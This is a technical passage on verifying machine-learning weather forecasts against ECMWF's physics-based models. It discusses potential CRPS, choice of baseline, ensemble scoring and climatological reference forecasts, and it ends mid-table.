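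The team suspected that training on long chains of steps was the cause, and tested this on another learned model, NVIDIA's Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO). They trained it first on single six-hour steps, then on chains of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps. Longer chains considerably lowered the RMSE of single forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa, but improved the CRPS much less because the ensemble spread collapsed. Long-chain training therefore acts partly like averaging an ensemble. It probably also adds some skill, because Lam and colleagues had found that GraphCast versions trained on longer chains kept a lower RMSE even after every version was optimally blurred.

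The near-tie is limited evidence about the weather people feel, because the main results cover only geopotential and temperature well above the ground, at lead times from two to eight days. A lagged ensemble also combines newer and older forecasts with equal weight, although the newer ones are more accurate. Gneiting and colleagues point out that its CRPS is far better than that of ECMWF's operational ensemble, most likely because some of its members have shorter lead times. Still, the experiment shows that a large lead in RMSE can shrink to almost nothing when the score takes uncertainty into account.

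### The potential CRPS, step by step

Gneiting and colleagues build the distributions differently, using only the forecast for the lead time being scored. Their measure, the potential CRPS, is the CRPS a single forecast gets when it is converted into probabilities in the best way that preserves the order of the forecasts. The calculation has three steps.

1. For one model, variable, lead time and grid point, collect all pairs of forecast and outcome in the test year. WeatherBench 2 supplies 732 pairs for 2020.
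2. Assign a probability distribution to every forecast value. Choose the distributions that give the lowest mean CRPS over all the pairs, under one condition: a higher forecast may not lead to a lower distribution. If the model forecasts 18 °C on one day and 16 °C on another, every percentile for the 18 °C day must be at least as high as for the 16 °C day.
3. Take the mean CRPS of these distributions. Repeat for all 29,040 grid points and average the results, weighted by area.

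The second step uses isotonic distributional regression. The version that takes a single forecast as input is called EasyUQ (Easy Uncertainty Quantification). An invented four-day example shows how it works.

| Forecast (°C) | Outcome (°C) | Distribution after the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 15 for certain |
| 16 | 19 | 17 or 19, half each |
| 18 | 17 | 17 or 19, half each |
| 20 | 21 | 21 for certain |

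With the four days ordered from lowest to highest forecast, the temperature exceeded 18 °C on the second and fourth. The estimated chance of exceeding 18 °C must not fall as the forecast rises, but the temperature was above 18 °C on the second day and not on the third. The algorithm therefore pools those two days and gives each a chance of one half. It repeats this procedure for every other threshold, and the results form the distributions in the table. Their CRPS is zero on the first and last days and 0.5 °C on the middle two, so the potential CRPS is 0.25 °C.

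The potential CRPS depends only on the order of a model's forecasts, not their size. It would stay the same if every forecast were 3 °C too low, or if the model halved all its departures from the average. Gneiting and colleagues call this invariance under strictly increasing transformations. Because of it, simply damping the forecasts at a grid point doesn't improve the score. Blurring that mixes a point with its neighbours can still change the order of the forecasts there, and the score then depends on how much information the blurred value contains.

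In the storm example, a forecaster who always predicts 15 m/s and one who guesses the storm's position at random have the same potential CRPS over many such days. Neither forecast contains information about where the storm will hit, so the conversion turns both into even odds of 10 and 20 m/s, which have a CRPS of 2.5 m/s.

Gneiting and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a simulation with 10,000 cases, in which an artificial weather state determines the probability distribution of an outcome. They make four forecasts from this state: the state itself, and the mean, median and 90th percentile of the outcome given that state. All four contain the same information because each rises whenever the others do. The quantile loss in the table scores forecasts of the 90th percentile, and it penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. Lower is better in every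 column.

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** | 3.52 |

Each conventional score ranks a different forecast best, but the potential CRPS is the same for all four. When the researchers used the same forecasts to predict the square of the outcome, the 90th percentile scored best on all three conventional scores, simply because its values were larger, while the potential CRPS was again equal for all four.

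### The ranking when all models start from the same analysis

Gneiting and colleagues applied the measure to WeatherBench 2's forecasts of 2-metre temperature, 10-metre wind speed and sea-level pressure at lead times of one, three, five, seven and ten days. In their cleanest comparison, HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all started from ECMWF's operational analysis, which was also the ground truth. This meant that no model had the advantage of later observations in its starting data or was scored against a different analysis from the one it started from.

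GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for all three variables at all five lead times. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on wind and pressure but did worse on temperature. For temperature, the potential CRPS ranged from about 0.2 °C at one day to just under 1 °C at ten days.

GraphCast still led on every surface variable tested when scored by potential CRPS, which damping cannot improve, and this answers much of the objection to RMSE. The measure also does not favour learned models by construction. In the first WeatherBench's forecasts of 850 hPa temperature for 2017 and 2018, the physics-based models were clearly ahead of the early learned ones on both potential CRPS and RMSE.

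The comparison is flawed for GraphCast, however, because the version used had gone through extra training on ECMWF's operational data from 2016 to 2021, as Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. That period includes the test year, 2020, so the model was tested on weather it had trained on. Pangu-Weather had no such extra training, so its wins over HRES on wind and pressure don't have this problem. The GraphCast version that starts from ERA5 provides a partial check, because its training data ended in 2019. It also led on wind and pressure, whichever analysis served as the truth, but its temperature ranking against HRES depended on that choice. GraphCast's lead on wind and pressure is therefore well supported, but its lead on temperature is much less so.

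### What the potential CRPS leaves out

The conversion into probabilities is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it. In the four-day example, it gave the coldest and warmest days a certain and correct forecast, which no real method could have done in advance. With 732 cases the effect is smaller but remains, so the potential CRPS is somewhat better than a forecasting service could achieve with a conversion fitted to earlier years.

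Biegert and colleagues tested how much in-sample fitting affects the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES, using a version of the score that concentrates on extreme values. They fitted the conversion on 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. Both models' scores worsened by similar amounts, which were larger than the difference between the models, but the ranking stayed mostly the same. In-sample fitting therefore makes the absolute scores too good without obviously favouring one kind of model.

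A real ensemble also has information that a single forecast lacks, such as how uncertain the weather is on a particular day, and this works in the opposite direction. Gneiting and colleagues compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble at each grid point. The two agreed closely, though the potential CRPS was slightly better than the ensemble's CRPS at one day and slightly worse at seven and ten days. For HRES, at least, the potential CRPS is a realistic estimate of how well forecasters can do with the model.

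The potential CRPS does not measure the quality of the forecast as issued. A model that is 3 °C too cold in a town every day can have an excellent potential CRPS, even though its raw output would mislead anyone who reads it. The conversion also removes much of the effect of GraphCast's local temperature biases from the comparison. It does not remove every bias, because it pools the two daily forecast runs at each point, and a single conversion cannot fully correct a model that is too warm by day and too cold by night. The potential CRPS is more relevant for services that already correct raw output before publishing it, while RMSE and bias remain more relevant for users who take the raw output.

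The potential CRPS also scores each variable, place and lead time separately, so it ignores information from neighbouring points and cannot show whether a forecast map makes physical sense. Bonavita found that winds and pressure patterns in Pangu-Weather's forecasts became less consistent with each other as lead time increased. The implied vertical air motions over the sea, which are closely linked to rain, were about 40 percent weaker than in physics-based forecasts started from ERA5, although that check covered only a few days in September 2023. A model can therefore have the best potential CRPS for wind and for pressure at every point and still misrepresent the structure of a storm, which matters to anyone planning for a whole river basin or a network of wind farms.

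## Which physics-based forecast is the opponent

GraphCast kept a smaller lead over HRES when the score changed, but comparing a learned model with a different physics-based forecast can reverse the result. The learned model may be compared with a single run of the physics-based model, an older version of that model with better starting data, the average of an ensemble, the whole ensemble, or an ensemble that a weather service has corrected statistically. Beating one of these does not imply beating the others. The result also depends on the year of the physics-based forecasts, since a model that beat those of 2018 may lose to those of 2026.

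### HRES, a moving target

If a learned model has a lower RMSE than HRES at day seven, the lead may come from averaging rather than from a better description of the atmosphere. In WeatherBench 2, ECMWF's own ensemble mean also had a lower RMSE than HRES beyond a lead time of about two days.

HRES also keeps improving. In ECMWF's annual verification report, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found that HRES had become slightly better than Pangu-Weather in the upper air, though the best learned models were still ahead by about a third of a forecast day. That lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain their models on recent analyses.

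The largest recent improvement in ECMWF's near-surface forecasts came with Cycle 49r1, introduced on 12 November 2024. In the northern winter, it improved the ensemble's CRPS for 2-metre temperature by 11 percent at day one and 2 percent at day ten. For 10-metre wind speed, the gains were 12 and 6 percent. The cycle started using day and night temperature readings from weather stations in 4D-Var, added a description of cities to the model, and revised the formula for 10-metre wind. The 11 percent gain at day one is as large as many of the leads reported in papers on learned models, so a learned model's win over the HRES of 2018 or 2020 is weak evidence that it would beat the current one at forecasting the next day's temperature. Learned models that start from ECMWF's analysis also get part of the improvement.

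ECMWF does not always have the best physics-based forecast near the ground either. Haiden and colleagues report that the German weather service, DWD, has better ensemble forecasts of 2-metre temperature in the first days, while ECMWF leads in the medium range. ECMWF also runs a 4.4 km version of its model daily, out to five days, for the European Union's Destination Earth programme. Its temperature and wind errors are a few percent smaller than those of the 9 km version. A learned model can therefore beat HRES without beating the best physics-based forecast available, especially in the first few days.

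### The physics-based model started from ERA5

In research tests, learned models usually start from ERA5, while HRES starts from the operational analysis, so a difference in scores reflects both the model and its starting data. To separate the two, Rasp and colleagues added 10-day forecasts for 2020 to WeatherBench 2 that ECMWF had already run from ERA5 states, using the version of the IFS that produced ERA5. These forecasts start from the same data as the learned models, including observations made up to nine hours after the start time. They also use a similar grid and are scored against the same ground truth, so the remaining difference in scores comes mostly from using learned rules instead of physical equations.

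The way ERA5 assimilates observations affects the first hours of this comparison. It does so in 12-hour windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC, and within a window its hourly states closely follow a run of the IFS. For a forecast that starts at 00 UTC, the ground truth at 06 UTC comes from the same window, so a learned model only has to imitate the IFS to match it. By 12 UTC a new window has begun and new observations have shifted the state, so the model also has to predict the typical effect of assimilation. Rasp and colleagues found this effect in the scores, with the learned models' lead over HRES zigzagging every six hours. The physics-based forecast from ERA5 should be very hard to beat at six hours, because the ground truth closely follows the same model.

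This opponent is also old. ERA5 uses Cycle 41r2 of the IFS on a 31 km grid, while the operational analysis now uses Cycle 50r1 on a 9 km grid (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*). Rasp and colleagues expected the 2020 operational model to be more skilful than ERA5's, apart from any difference in starting conditions. Beating the ERA5-started forecast shows that learned rules outperform the equations as ECMWF solved them in 2016, given equal information. That helps a scientist understand where the gain comes from, but it does not tell a user which of today's forecasts to trust. The test also omits rain, because the benchmark's team could not obtain rain data for these forecasts.

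ECMWF uses forecasts from ERA5 as a fixed baseline. Some years are easier to forecast than others, but the ERA5 model stays the same, so the gap between its forecasts and the operational ones shows progress with much of that variation removed. To compare ERA5 with the ensemble, Haiden and colleagues turn each ERA5 forecast into a normal distribution, using the mean and standard deviation of ERA5's forecast errors over the previous 30 days. By this measure, the ensemble's upper-air forecasts for day five reached their highest skill so far after the November 2024 upgrade. The physics-based model that users receive has thus moved well ahead of the one in the like-for-like test.

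### The ENS mean

The ENS mean is the toughest physics-based opponent on RMSE beyond the first days, and simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose an ensemble is perfect, so that the real weather behaves like one more member drawn from the same distribution, with variance *σ*². The expected squared errors are then

$$\text{single member: } 2\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{mean of } M \text{ members: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

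A single member's error comes from its own random departure from the ensemble mean and from that of the real weather. Averaging 50 members removes almost all of the first part, which leaves a squared error of 1.02*σ*² and an RMSE 29 percent lower than a single member's. An infinitely large ensemble would lower the RMSE by only another 1 percent.

A learned model can therefore beat HRES at long lead times by smoothing alone, but it cannot beat the ENS mean that way because the ENS mean is already smooth. Clearly beating the ENS mean requires a better model, better starting data or the removal of systematic errors.

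In WeatherBench 2, single learned forecasts had lower RMSE than the ENS mean for only about the first three to six days. A claim that learned models beat physics-based ones for the whole ten days can therefore be true against HRES but false against the ENS mean, which averages physics-based forecasts from the same centre.

Newer models have not changed this picture much. For 500 hPa geopotential, Haiden and colleagues found that GraphCast and ECMWF's single learned forecast, AIFS Single, scored between the ENS mean and the single physics-based run. In slides for ECMWF's users, Haiden (2026) described AIFS as close to the ENS mean up to day five.

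### The full ensemble

The ENS mean discards the range of possible outcomes, and that range is the main reason to run an ensemble. A test of the range has to compare the learned system with the full ENS, using CRPS. A learned system with a lower CRPS gives better probabilities on average, for each variable and place taken separately. A single learned forecast is at a disadvantage on this score unless someone first converts it into probabilities.

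For most variables, a rival could gain little on ENS through better calibration alone. A common check of calibration is the spread–skill ratio, which divides the typical distance of the members from their mean by the RMSE of that mean. A ratio of one means that the members disagree about as much as they should. Rasp and colleagues found that ENS forecasts for 2020 were very well calibrated by this measure, especially at longer lead times, except for rain, where the members agreed too closely. A rival could therefore gain on rain by widening the range of its forecasts, but for temperature or wind it would have to be more accurate. The ratio is a global figure, however, and can hide errors that cancel between the tropics and higher latitudes. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM, the hybrid model, roughly matched ENS on upper-air variables that year.

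The number of members also affects the score. For a perfect ensemble of *M* members, the expected CRPS is

$$\text{CRPS}_M=\text{CRPS}_\infty\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

so 50 members cost 2 percent compared with an unlimited number, and 64 members cost 1.6 percent. A variant called the fair CRPS removes this penalty. The choice of variant cannot explain leads of 10 percent, but it matters for leads of one or two.

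### Post-processed forecasts

Weather services rarely publish raw model output. They compare past forecasts with what happened, estimate the systematic errors, and correct new forecasts for them. Forecasters have done this statistically since the 1970s. For an ensemble, a basic method shifts the mean to remove the bias and rescales the spread to match the typical error.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose an ensemble is on average 1 °C too cold in a town and its members have a standard deviation of 1 °C. After the bias is removed, its errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the distributions are normal, the raw forecast has an expected CRPS of 1.40 °C. Removing the bias lowers it to 1.22 °C, and widening the spread to 2 °C lowers it to 1.13 °C. Together, the two corrections reduce the CRPS by 19 percent without adding any new information about the day's weather.

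Rasp and colleagues cite earlier studies in which post-processing improved the CRPS of physics-based forecasts by up to 20 percent, depending on the variable. Learned models typically lead by less than that in the medium range.

They also argue that learned models already do part of this post-processing. A physics-based model repeats its systematic errors in every run, because its equations and parameterizations do not adapt to past mistakes. A learned model trains on ERA5, where assimilated observations have moved the states away from what the physics-based model would produce alone. If the IFS is usually too warm in some region and assimilation usually cools it, the network learns that cooling, and its raw output includes a correction that HRES lacks. Rasp and colleagues conclude that the fair opponent would be a post-processed physics-based forecast.

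Learned models gain from post-processing too. Their training removes errors relative to ERA5, not relative to thermometer readings, and GraphCast's local temperature biases were larger than those of HRES from about day four. The clearest evidence comes from Google's learned ensemble, *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), which includes a network component trained directly on temperature and humidity measurements from weather stations, ships and buoys. At short lead times, this component's CRPS for 2-metre temperature was up to 30 percent lower than that of WeatherNext 2, which trained on analyses. Some of that gain comes from a finer grid and a better model, but it could not have been so large if training on analyses had already removed the errors relative to direct measurements.

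A fair comparison would correct both forecasts. The potential CRPS does this in an idealized form, and GraphCast kept its lead on wind and pressure under that score. The test of WeatherNext 3 corrected only the learned model. Its station component had a CRPS for temperature up to 40 percent lower than that of ENS, which received only a standard adjustment for the height of each station. As an illustration, if full post-processing had improved ENS by 20 percent, a figure taken from other data, the 40 percent lead would have shrunk to 25 percent. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues scored their model at stations that it had not seen in training, and post-processing for such places is harder and still a subject of research. Raw ENS is therefore a more reasonable opponent for a village without a weather station than for a city with decades of records.

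### Learned ensembles against ENS

Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in *Nature* in December 2024, was the first learned ensemble reported to beat ENS broadly. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise produces a different ensemble member. Google reports that GenCast beat ENS on more than 96 percent of the targets in its test. As with GraphCast's 1,380 targets, this share does not show how large the wins were or how many were near the ground. The test year was 2019, when ENS still ran on its coarser 0.2-degree grid.

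WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's AIFS ENS produce each member's step in a single pass, which is much cheaper. A random vector enters the network and changes its internal scaling, so that the same starting state leads to different forecasts. For each training example the network produces two members, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the training minimises an estimate of the CRPS against the true value *y*. In its simplest form this is

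$$\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-y|+\tfrac{1}{2}|x_2-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

As in the full CRPS, the last term rewards spread, so the network cannot score well by producing the same smooth forecast twice. This removes the main reason that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast produced blurred forecasts. AIFS ENS uses a slight variant of the formula, and its training also compares two members at a time, according to an article in the ECMWF Newsletter.

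AIFS ENS and WeatherNext get part of their spread in different ways. AIFS ENS starts its 50 perturbed members from the perturbed states of ENS, so it still relies on the physics-based ensemble to estimate how uncertain today's weather is. WeatherNext adds variety by using several separately trained networks, four in WeatherNext 2 and two in WeatherNext 3. Google announced WeatherNext 2 in *WeatherNext 2* (2025) on 17 November 2025. It makes 64 members and, according to Google, improves on GenCast by around 10 to 20 percent.

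WeatherNext 3 followed on 3 September 2026. It uses images from geostationary satellites as well as analyses, starts a new 15-day forecast every hour, and gives surface variables on a 0.1-degree grid, as fine as ENS's. In the main test, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues trained it on data up to the end of 2023 and scored its forecasts for 2024. In the upper air, its medium-range CRPS was roughly 5 percent lower than WeatherNext 2's, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. It also beat WeatherNext 2 on every surface variable, most clearly on 2-metre temperature. This lead shrank but remained when the team scored only the half-degree grid points that both models share, so the finer grid explains part of it. The lead over ENS was larger still, except in some forecasts for six and occasionally 12 hours ahead. The six-hour forecasts have little practical value, because a forecast takes about seven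 hours to reach its users.

The comparison with ENS has two small flaws that bias it in opposite directions. Part of the ENS data came from an archive that stores forecasts at reduced resolution, which the team estimates added about 0.02 °C to ENS's CRPS for 2-metre temperature on the grid. The scoring slightly favoured ENS, because the team used the fair CRPS for ENS's 48 members, while WeatherNext 3's score included the 1.6 percent penalty for having 64 members. Both effects are much smaller than the gap between the two models.

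The version of the IFS matters more. For most of 2024, ENS ran on Cycle 48r1, before the upgrade that improved its near-surface forecasts by more than 10 percent at day one in the northern winter. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues therefore also ran a test on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 beat the new version of AIFS ENS on all upper-air variables, by about 10 percent on average in the first week. At weather stations, its 10-metre wind forecasts had a CRPS about 5 percent lower than those of the other systems. AIFS ENS roughly matched WeatherNext 2 on temperature and was slightly worse on wind, but its rain forecasts, checked against gauges, were much better than those of both WeatherNext 2 and ENS. The team warns that six summer weeks are a small sample. ENS was also scored on a 0.25-degree grid, which is coarser than the one it runs on.

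The main evidence on AIFS ENS comes from ECMWF. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's learned forecasts typically had medium-range errors 5 to 15 percent lower than those of their physics-based counterparts for most upper-air and surface variables.

| Learned ensemble | Period of the test | Physics-based opponent | Was it the current version? |
|---|---|---|---|
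| GenCast | 2019 | ENS on a 0.2° grid | In the test year, but ECMWF had replaced it by publication |
| WeatherNext 3 | 2024 | ENS, Cycle 48r1 until 12 November, then 49r1 | In the test year, but Cycle 50r1 was running by publication |
| AIFS ENS, first version | from July 2025 | ENS, Cycle 49r1 | Yes, until May 2026 |
| WeatherNext 3, live version | July–August 2026 | ENS, Cycle 50r1, on a 0.25° grid | Yes, but not at full resolution |

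Unlike GenCast, WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS are trained mainly on the CRPS of each variable and place separately, a score that does not detect some flaws in individual ensemble members. Single members of WeatherNext 3 contain hexagonal patterns from the network's internal mesh, most visibly in rain, and their station temperatures jump at every six-hour step. These flaws are largely absent from the forecast probabilities, so they matter mainly to users who need a realistic sequence of weather from one member.

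### What runs in operation now

Learned models now run beside physics-based ones at the main public forecasting centres. ECMWF put AIFS Single into operation in February 2025 and AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025. Both run four times a day, out to 15 days, on a grid of about 31 km. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a learned model, AIGFS, and a learned ensemble in December 2025. It built AIGFS by retraining GraphCast on NOAA's own analyses. WeatherNext 3 also runs live and supplies forecasts to Google's search engine and maps.

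HRES no longer exists as a separate product. According to ECMWF, the data stream formerly called HRES became the new ensemble control when Cycle 50r1 ended the duplicate run in May 2026. Its grid and time steps stayed the same. A paper that now compares a learned model with "HRES" is comparing it with the unperturbed member of ENS.

Cycle 50r1 also changed the forecasts, through a new ocean and sea-ice model, closer coupling between ocean and atmosphere in the assimilation, more use of temperature readings from weather stations, and a new treatment of showers that lets rain drift inland from the sea. Results near the ground were mixed. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that most surface scores of the single forecast improved by 1 to 4 percent. In the ensemble, 2-metre temperature, humidity and cloud cover improved by 1 to 5 percent, but temperature in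 the tropics became worse by a similar amount. Ensemble scores for 10-metre wind and rain worsened by 1 to 3 percent. For wind, ECMWF had deliberately reduced the spread because Cycle 49r1 had made some members too extreme. The new cycle forecasts light rain too often, but it is better at amounts above 10 mm a day.

Changes of this size are small compared with AIFS's lead of 5 to 15 percent, so Cycle 50r1 alone is unlikely to have closed the gap. The new cycle also created a problem for AIFS, which starts from the analysis that the cycle produces. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of several ways to retrain the model for the new starting data. ECMWF launched version 2 of both AIFS models on the same day as the new cycle. Learned models that depend on a physics-based analysis need adapting whenever the centre substantially changes that analysis.

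### ECMWF's own verification near the ground

ECMWF runs both kinds of forecast and its annual verification covers both on live data, so it has less reason than an outside developer to favour either. Haiden and Chevallier report that the learned forecasts were about 10 percent better for rain in the medium range, equivalent to half a day to a full day of lead time. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* says AIFS is ahead for most surface variables, but calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the ocean and land. The AIFS grid is still more than three times as coarse as the physics-based model's.

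The temperature advantage is greatest in calm winter weather. On still, clear nights, cold air settles near the ground under warmer air, and small errors in how a model mixes the two layers produce large errors at 2 metres. ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the national weather services that use its forecasts, singled out these conditions as a strength of AIFS. It also noted that AIFS leads on 10-metre wind, by more over flat land than over complex terrain.

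ECMWF also tracks how often its 2-metre temperature forecasts have large errors, defined as a CRPS above 5 °C. In the physics-based ensemble, the share of large errors at day five fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent over 20 years, with a marked drop after Cycle 49r1. In the extratropical winter, Haiden found typically 10 to 20 percent fewer large errors in AIFS ENS than in ENS, and occasionally 50 percent fewer. Over Europe, AIFS ENS did not always have fewer large errors, even though the committee considered its average lead especially strong there.

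The ranking among single learned forecasts also shifts with retraining. Haiden and colleagues found that, after AIFS Single improved strongly in the winter of 2023–24, it and Microsoft's Aurora were ahead of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast for 2-metre temperature at day five. For wind speed, AIFS Single was level with GraphCast. The committee also noted that AIFS had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months, which fits the tendency of learned models to fall behind until someone retrains them.

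### Live scoreboards

Live scoring avoids two weaknesses of tests on past years. A model may have trained on the test weather, as the version of GraphCast that started from operational analyses did, and the opponent may be out of date by the time readers see the result. Brightband, a company that develops learned weather models, runs *Operational WeatherBench*, a public website that ranks learned and physics-based models by their current forecasts and updates the scores daily with standard metrics and open tools. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) cites these live evaluations as independent support for the claim in its title.

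A live ranking depends on the period it covers, and a lead in summer is weak evidence about calm winter nights, when temperature forecasts differ most. It also depends on the same technical choices as any other test. When Rasp, Babenko and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with AIFS ENS, they found that the way ECMWF's analysis had been put on the 0.25-degree grid changed the scores noticeably, even though both versions came from the same raw data. They therefore scored each model against its own version of the analysis, and WeatherNext 3 still led on most surface variables and lead times.

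## The climatological reference: what counts as having no skill

Meteorologists judge whether a forecast has any skill by comparing it with climatology, the usual weather for the place and time of year, which needs no forecast model. A weak climatology makes every model look skilful and shrinks the differences between models. It usually cannot change which model is ahead, but it can under two common measures: an average of local skill scores and the anomaly correlation coefficient. Developers of learned models have used that coefficient to claim skilful forecasts beyond ten days.

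### Kinds of climatology, and persistence

CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide, lists random chance, climatology and persistence as typical unskilled reference forecasts. Climatology comes in several forms, and the differences matter.

A pooled (or unconditional) climatology treats all days of the year alike. In a town with hot summers and cold winters, its average is a mild spring temperature that is badly wrong for most of the year. A seasonal climatology has a separate value for each day of the year, so it accounts for July being warmer than January. It often has separate values for each hour too, which account for afternoons being warmer than nights.

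Either form can be a single value, usually an average, or a probability distribution of past outcomes. The choice matters when the score is the CRPS. If the temperature on some date follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, a forecast of only the average has an expected CRPS of 0.80*σ*, and a forecast of the whole distribution has 0.56*σ*. The second forecast would therefore get a skill score of 0.29 against the single-valued climatology despite using only the distribution of past outcomes, so a probabilistic forecast needs a probabilistic reference.

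Persistence forecasts that the present weather will continue. It can be hard to beat for the next few hours, but it soon becomes weak. If *r* is the correlation between today's departure from climatology and the departure some days later, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{persistence: } 2\sigma^2(1-r) \qquad\qquad \text{climatology: } \sigma^2$$

so persistence is better only while *r* is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, *r* would typically fall to 0.64 after two days, 0.51 after three and 0.41 after four, and climatology would be the better forecast from day four. According to ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, the errors of a physics-based model also level off towards those of persistence or a pure guess. That level is 41 percent above the RMSE of climatology, as ECMWF (2015) explains in an older edition of its user guide. In the medium range, then, climatology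 is the harder reference to beat.

### How WeatherBench 2 builds its climatology

Rasp and colleagues average ERA5 from 1990 to 2019 at each grid point, separately for each day of the year and time of day. If the temperature on a given date has a standard deviation of 3 °C from year to year, an average of 30 values would typically be off by about 0.5 °C. To reduce this noise, they include the surrounding days in a 61-day window, with weights that fall linearly to zero towards its ends.

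The window removes noise but also flattens the seasonal cycle, as Rasp and colleagues acknowledge. It reduces the amplitude of a smooth annual cycle by about 2 percent. Where the average temperature varies by 10 °C either side of its annual mean, the climatology is therefore about 0.2 °C too warm in midwinter and 0.2 °C too cool in midsummer. Faster changes are flattened more, with a cycle that repeats twice a year losing about 9 percent of its amplitude. The window should therefore work worst where the season changes abruptly, for example at the start of a monsoon.

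The benchmark also doesn't correct for the warming climate. The middle of the reference period is about 15 years before the test year, 2020. If a place warms by 0.2 °C per decade (an illustrative figure), the climatology is about 0.3 °C too cold for 2020. Where the weather is variable, with a temperature variance of 9 °C², this offset raises climatology's squared error by only 1 percent. Over a tropical sea with a variance of 0.25 °C², it raises the error by nearly 40 percent. A forecast that always gave the up-to-date average there would get a skill score of 0.28 without predicting any weather.

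For probabilistic scores, Rasp and colleagues use each of the 30 years as one member of an ensemble, without smoothing. ENS and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM came close to this reference towards the end of two weeks, in line with the expected limit of about 15 days. For some variables, however, a gap remained after the curves had flattened. Rasp and colleagues suggest that the climatology may be imperfect, that the forecasts may still have some real skill, especially for pressure and temperature, or that the climate may have changed noticeably over the 30 years. A small positive skill for temperature at two weeks is therefore weak evidence of a useful forecast.

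### How a weak reference inflates skill

In a hypothetical place, half the days are summer days, which average 20 °C, and half are winter days, which average 0 °C. The variance around each average is 9 °C². The pooled average is 10 °C, which is 10 °C from each season's average, so the pooled variance is 9 + 10² = 109 °C². Two models forecast the temperature with mean squared errors of 4 and 5 °C².

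| Forecast | Mean squared error (°C²) | Skill against the pooled climatology | Skill against the seasonal climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0.963 | 0.556 |
| Model B | 5 | 0.954 | 0.444 |
| Season's average | 9 | 0.917 | 0 |

Both models look almost perfect against the pooled reference, but a forecast based only on the date scores 0.917. The difference between the models' skill scores also shrinks from 0.111 to 0.009, although model A's squared error is 20 percent lower than the other model's with either reference.

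Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed the same effect for differences between places. They imagined a planet with two small islands on which forecasting is impossible. Temperatures vary randomly around +*α* on one island and −*α* on the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts are 100 random draws from each island's climate, so they contain no information about any particular day. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

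To score such forecasts, meteorologists often use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, the reference became a 50 percent chance everywhere, and the random forecasts appeared skilful even though they reflected only that one island is warmer than the other. By their formulas, the skill score is about 0.46 when *α* is 1 and 0.91 when *α* is 2. Hamill and Juras point out that a pooled score makes it harder to tell a good model from a mediocre one, because both score close to perfect.

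The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored how well 25 winters of forecasts for the contiguous United States predicted more than 5 mm of rain in a day. They used the equitable threat score, which is the share of hits among all cases in which the event was forecast or happened, after removing the hits expected by chance. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled all grid points, but about 0.28 when they grouped the points into six classes by how often such rain falls and averaged the class scores. The pooled score mostly reflected the wetter regions, where the forecasts were better.

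Hamill and Juras recommend scoring places and seasons with different climates separately, or defining events by local percentiles, such as the warmest tenth of days at each place. They also advise checking that a climatological forecast scores zero before trusting a skill score. The pooled reference in the table fails that check because the season's average scores 0.917.

A reference can also be too strong. Scorers often calculate the climatology from the same days on which they test the forecasts, and the average of a small sample always fits that sample better than the true long-term average does. With ten independent days, the climatology's squared error is 10 percent too low on average, which makes the forecasts look worse than they are.

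### When the reference can reverse a ranking

Suppose a scorer tests two models against the same ground truth and the same climatology, and pools the errors over all places and dates before calculating the skill score. Let *E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ be the pooled errors of models X and Y, and *R* > 0 the pooled error of the climatology. Then

$$S_X-S_Y=\left(1-\frac{E_X}{R}\right)-\left(1-\frac{E_Y}{R}\right)=\frac{E_Y-E_X}{R}$$

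Since *R* is positive, X has the higher skill score exactly when it has the lower error. A weaker climatology increases *R* and narrows the gap, but no choice of climatology can reverse the order. The reference also cancels out of the ratio

$$\frac{1-S_X}{1-S_Y}=\frac{E_X}{E_Y}$$

so a reader can recover the relative errors of two models from their skill scores alone. In the table above, 0.037/0.046 and 0.444/0.556 both give 0.8. This is a useful check on a paper that reports skills of 0.96 and 0.95 and calls the models equal.

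The proof fails when the scorer calculates a skill score at each place and then averages the scores. Suppose climatology has a squared error of 4 at one place and 1 at another, and the two places count equally.

| | Error at the first place | Error at the second place | Skill from pooled errors | Average of local skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
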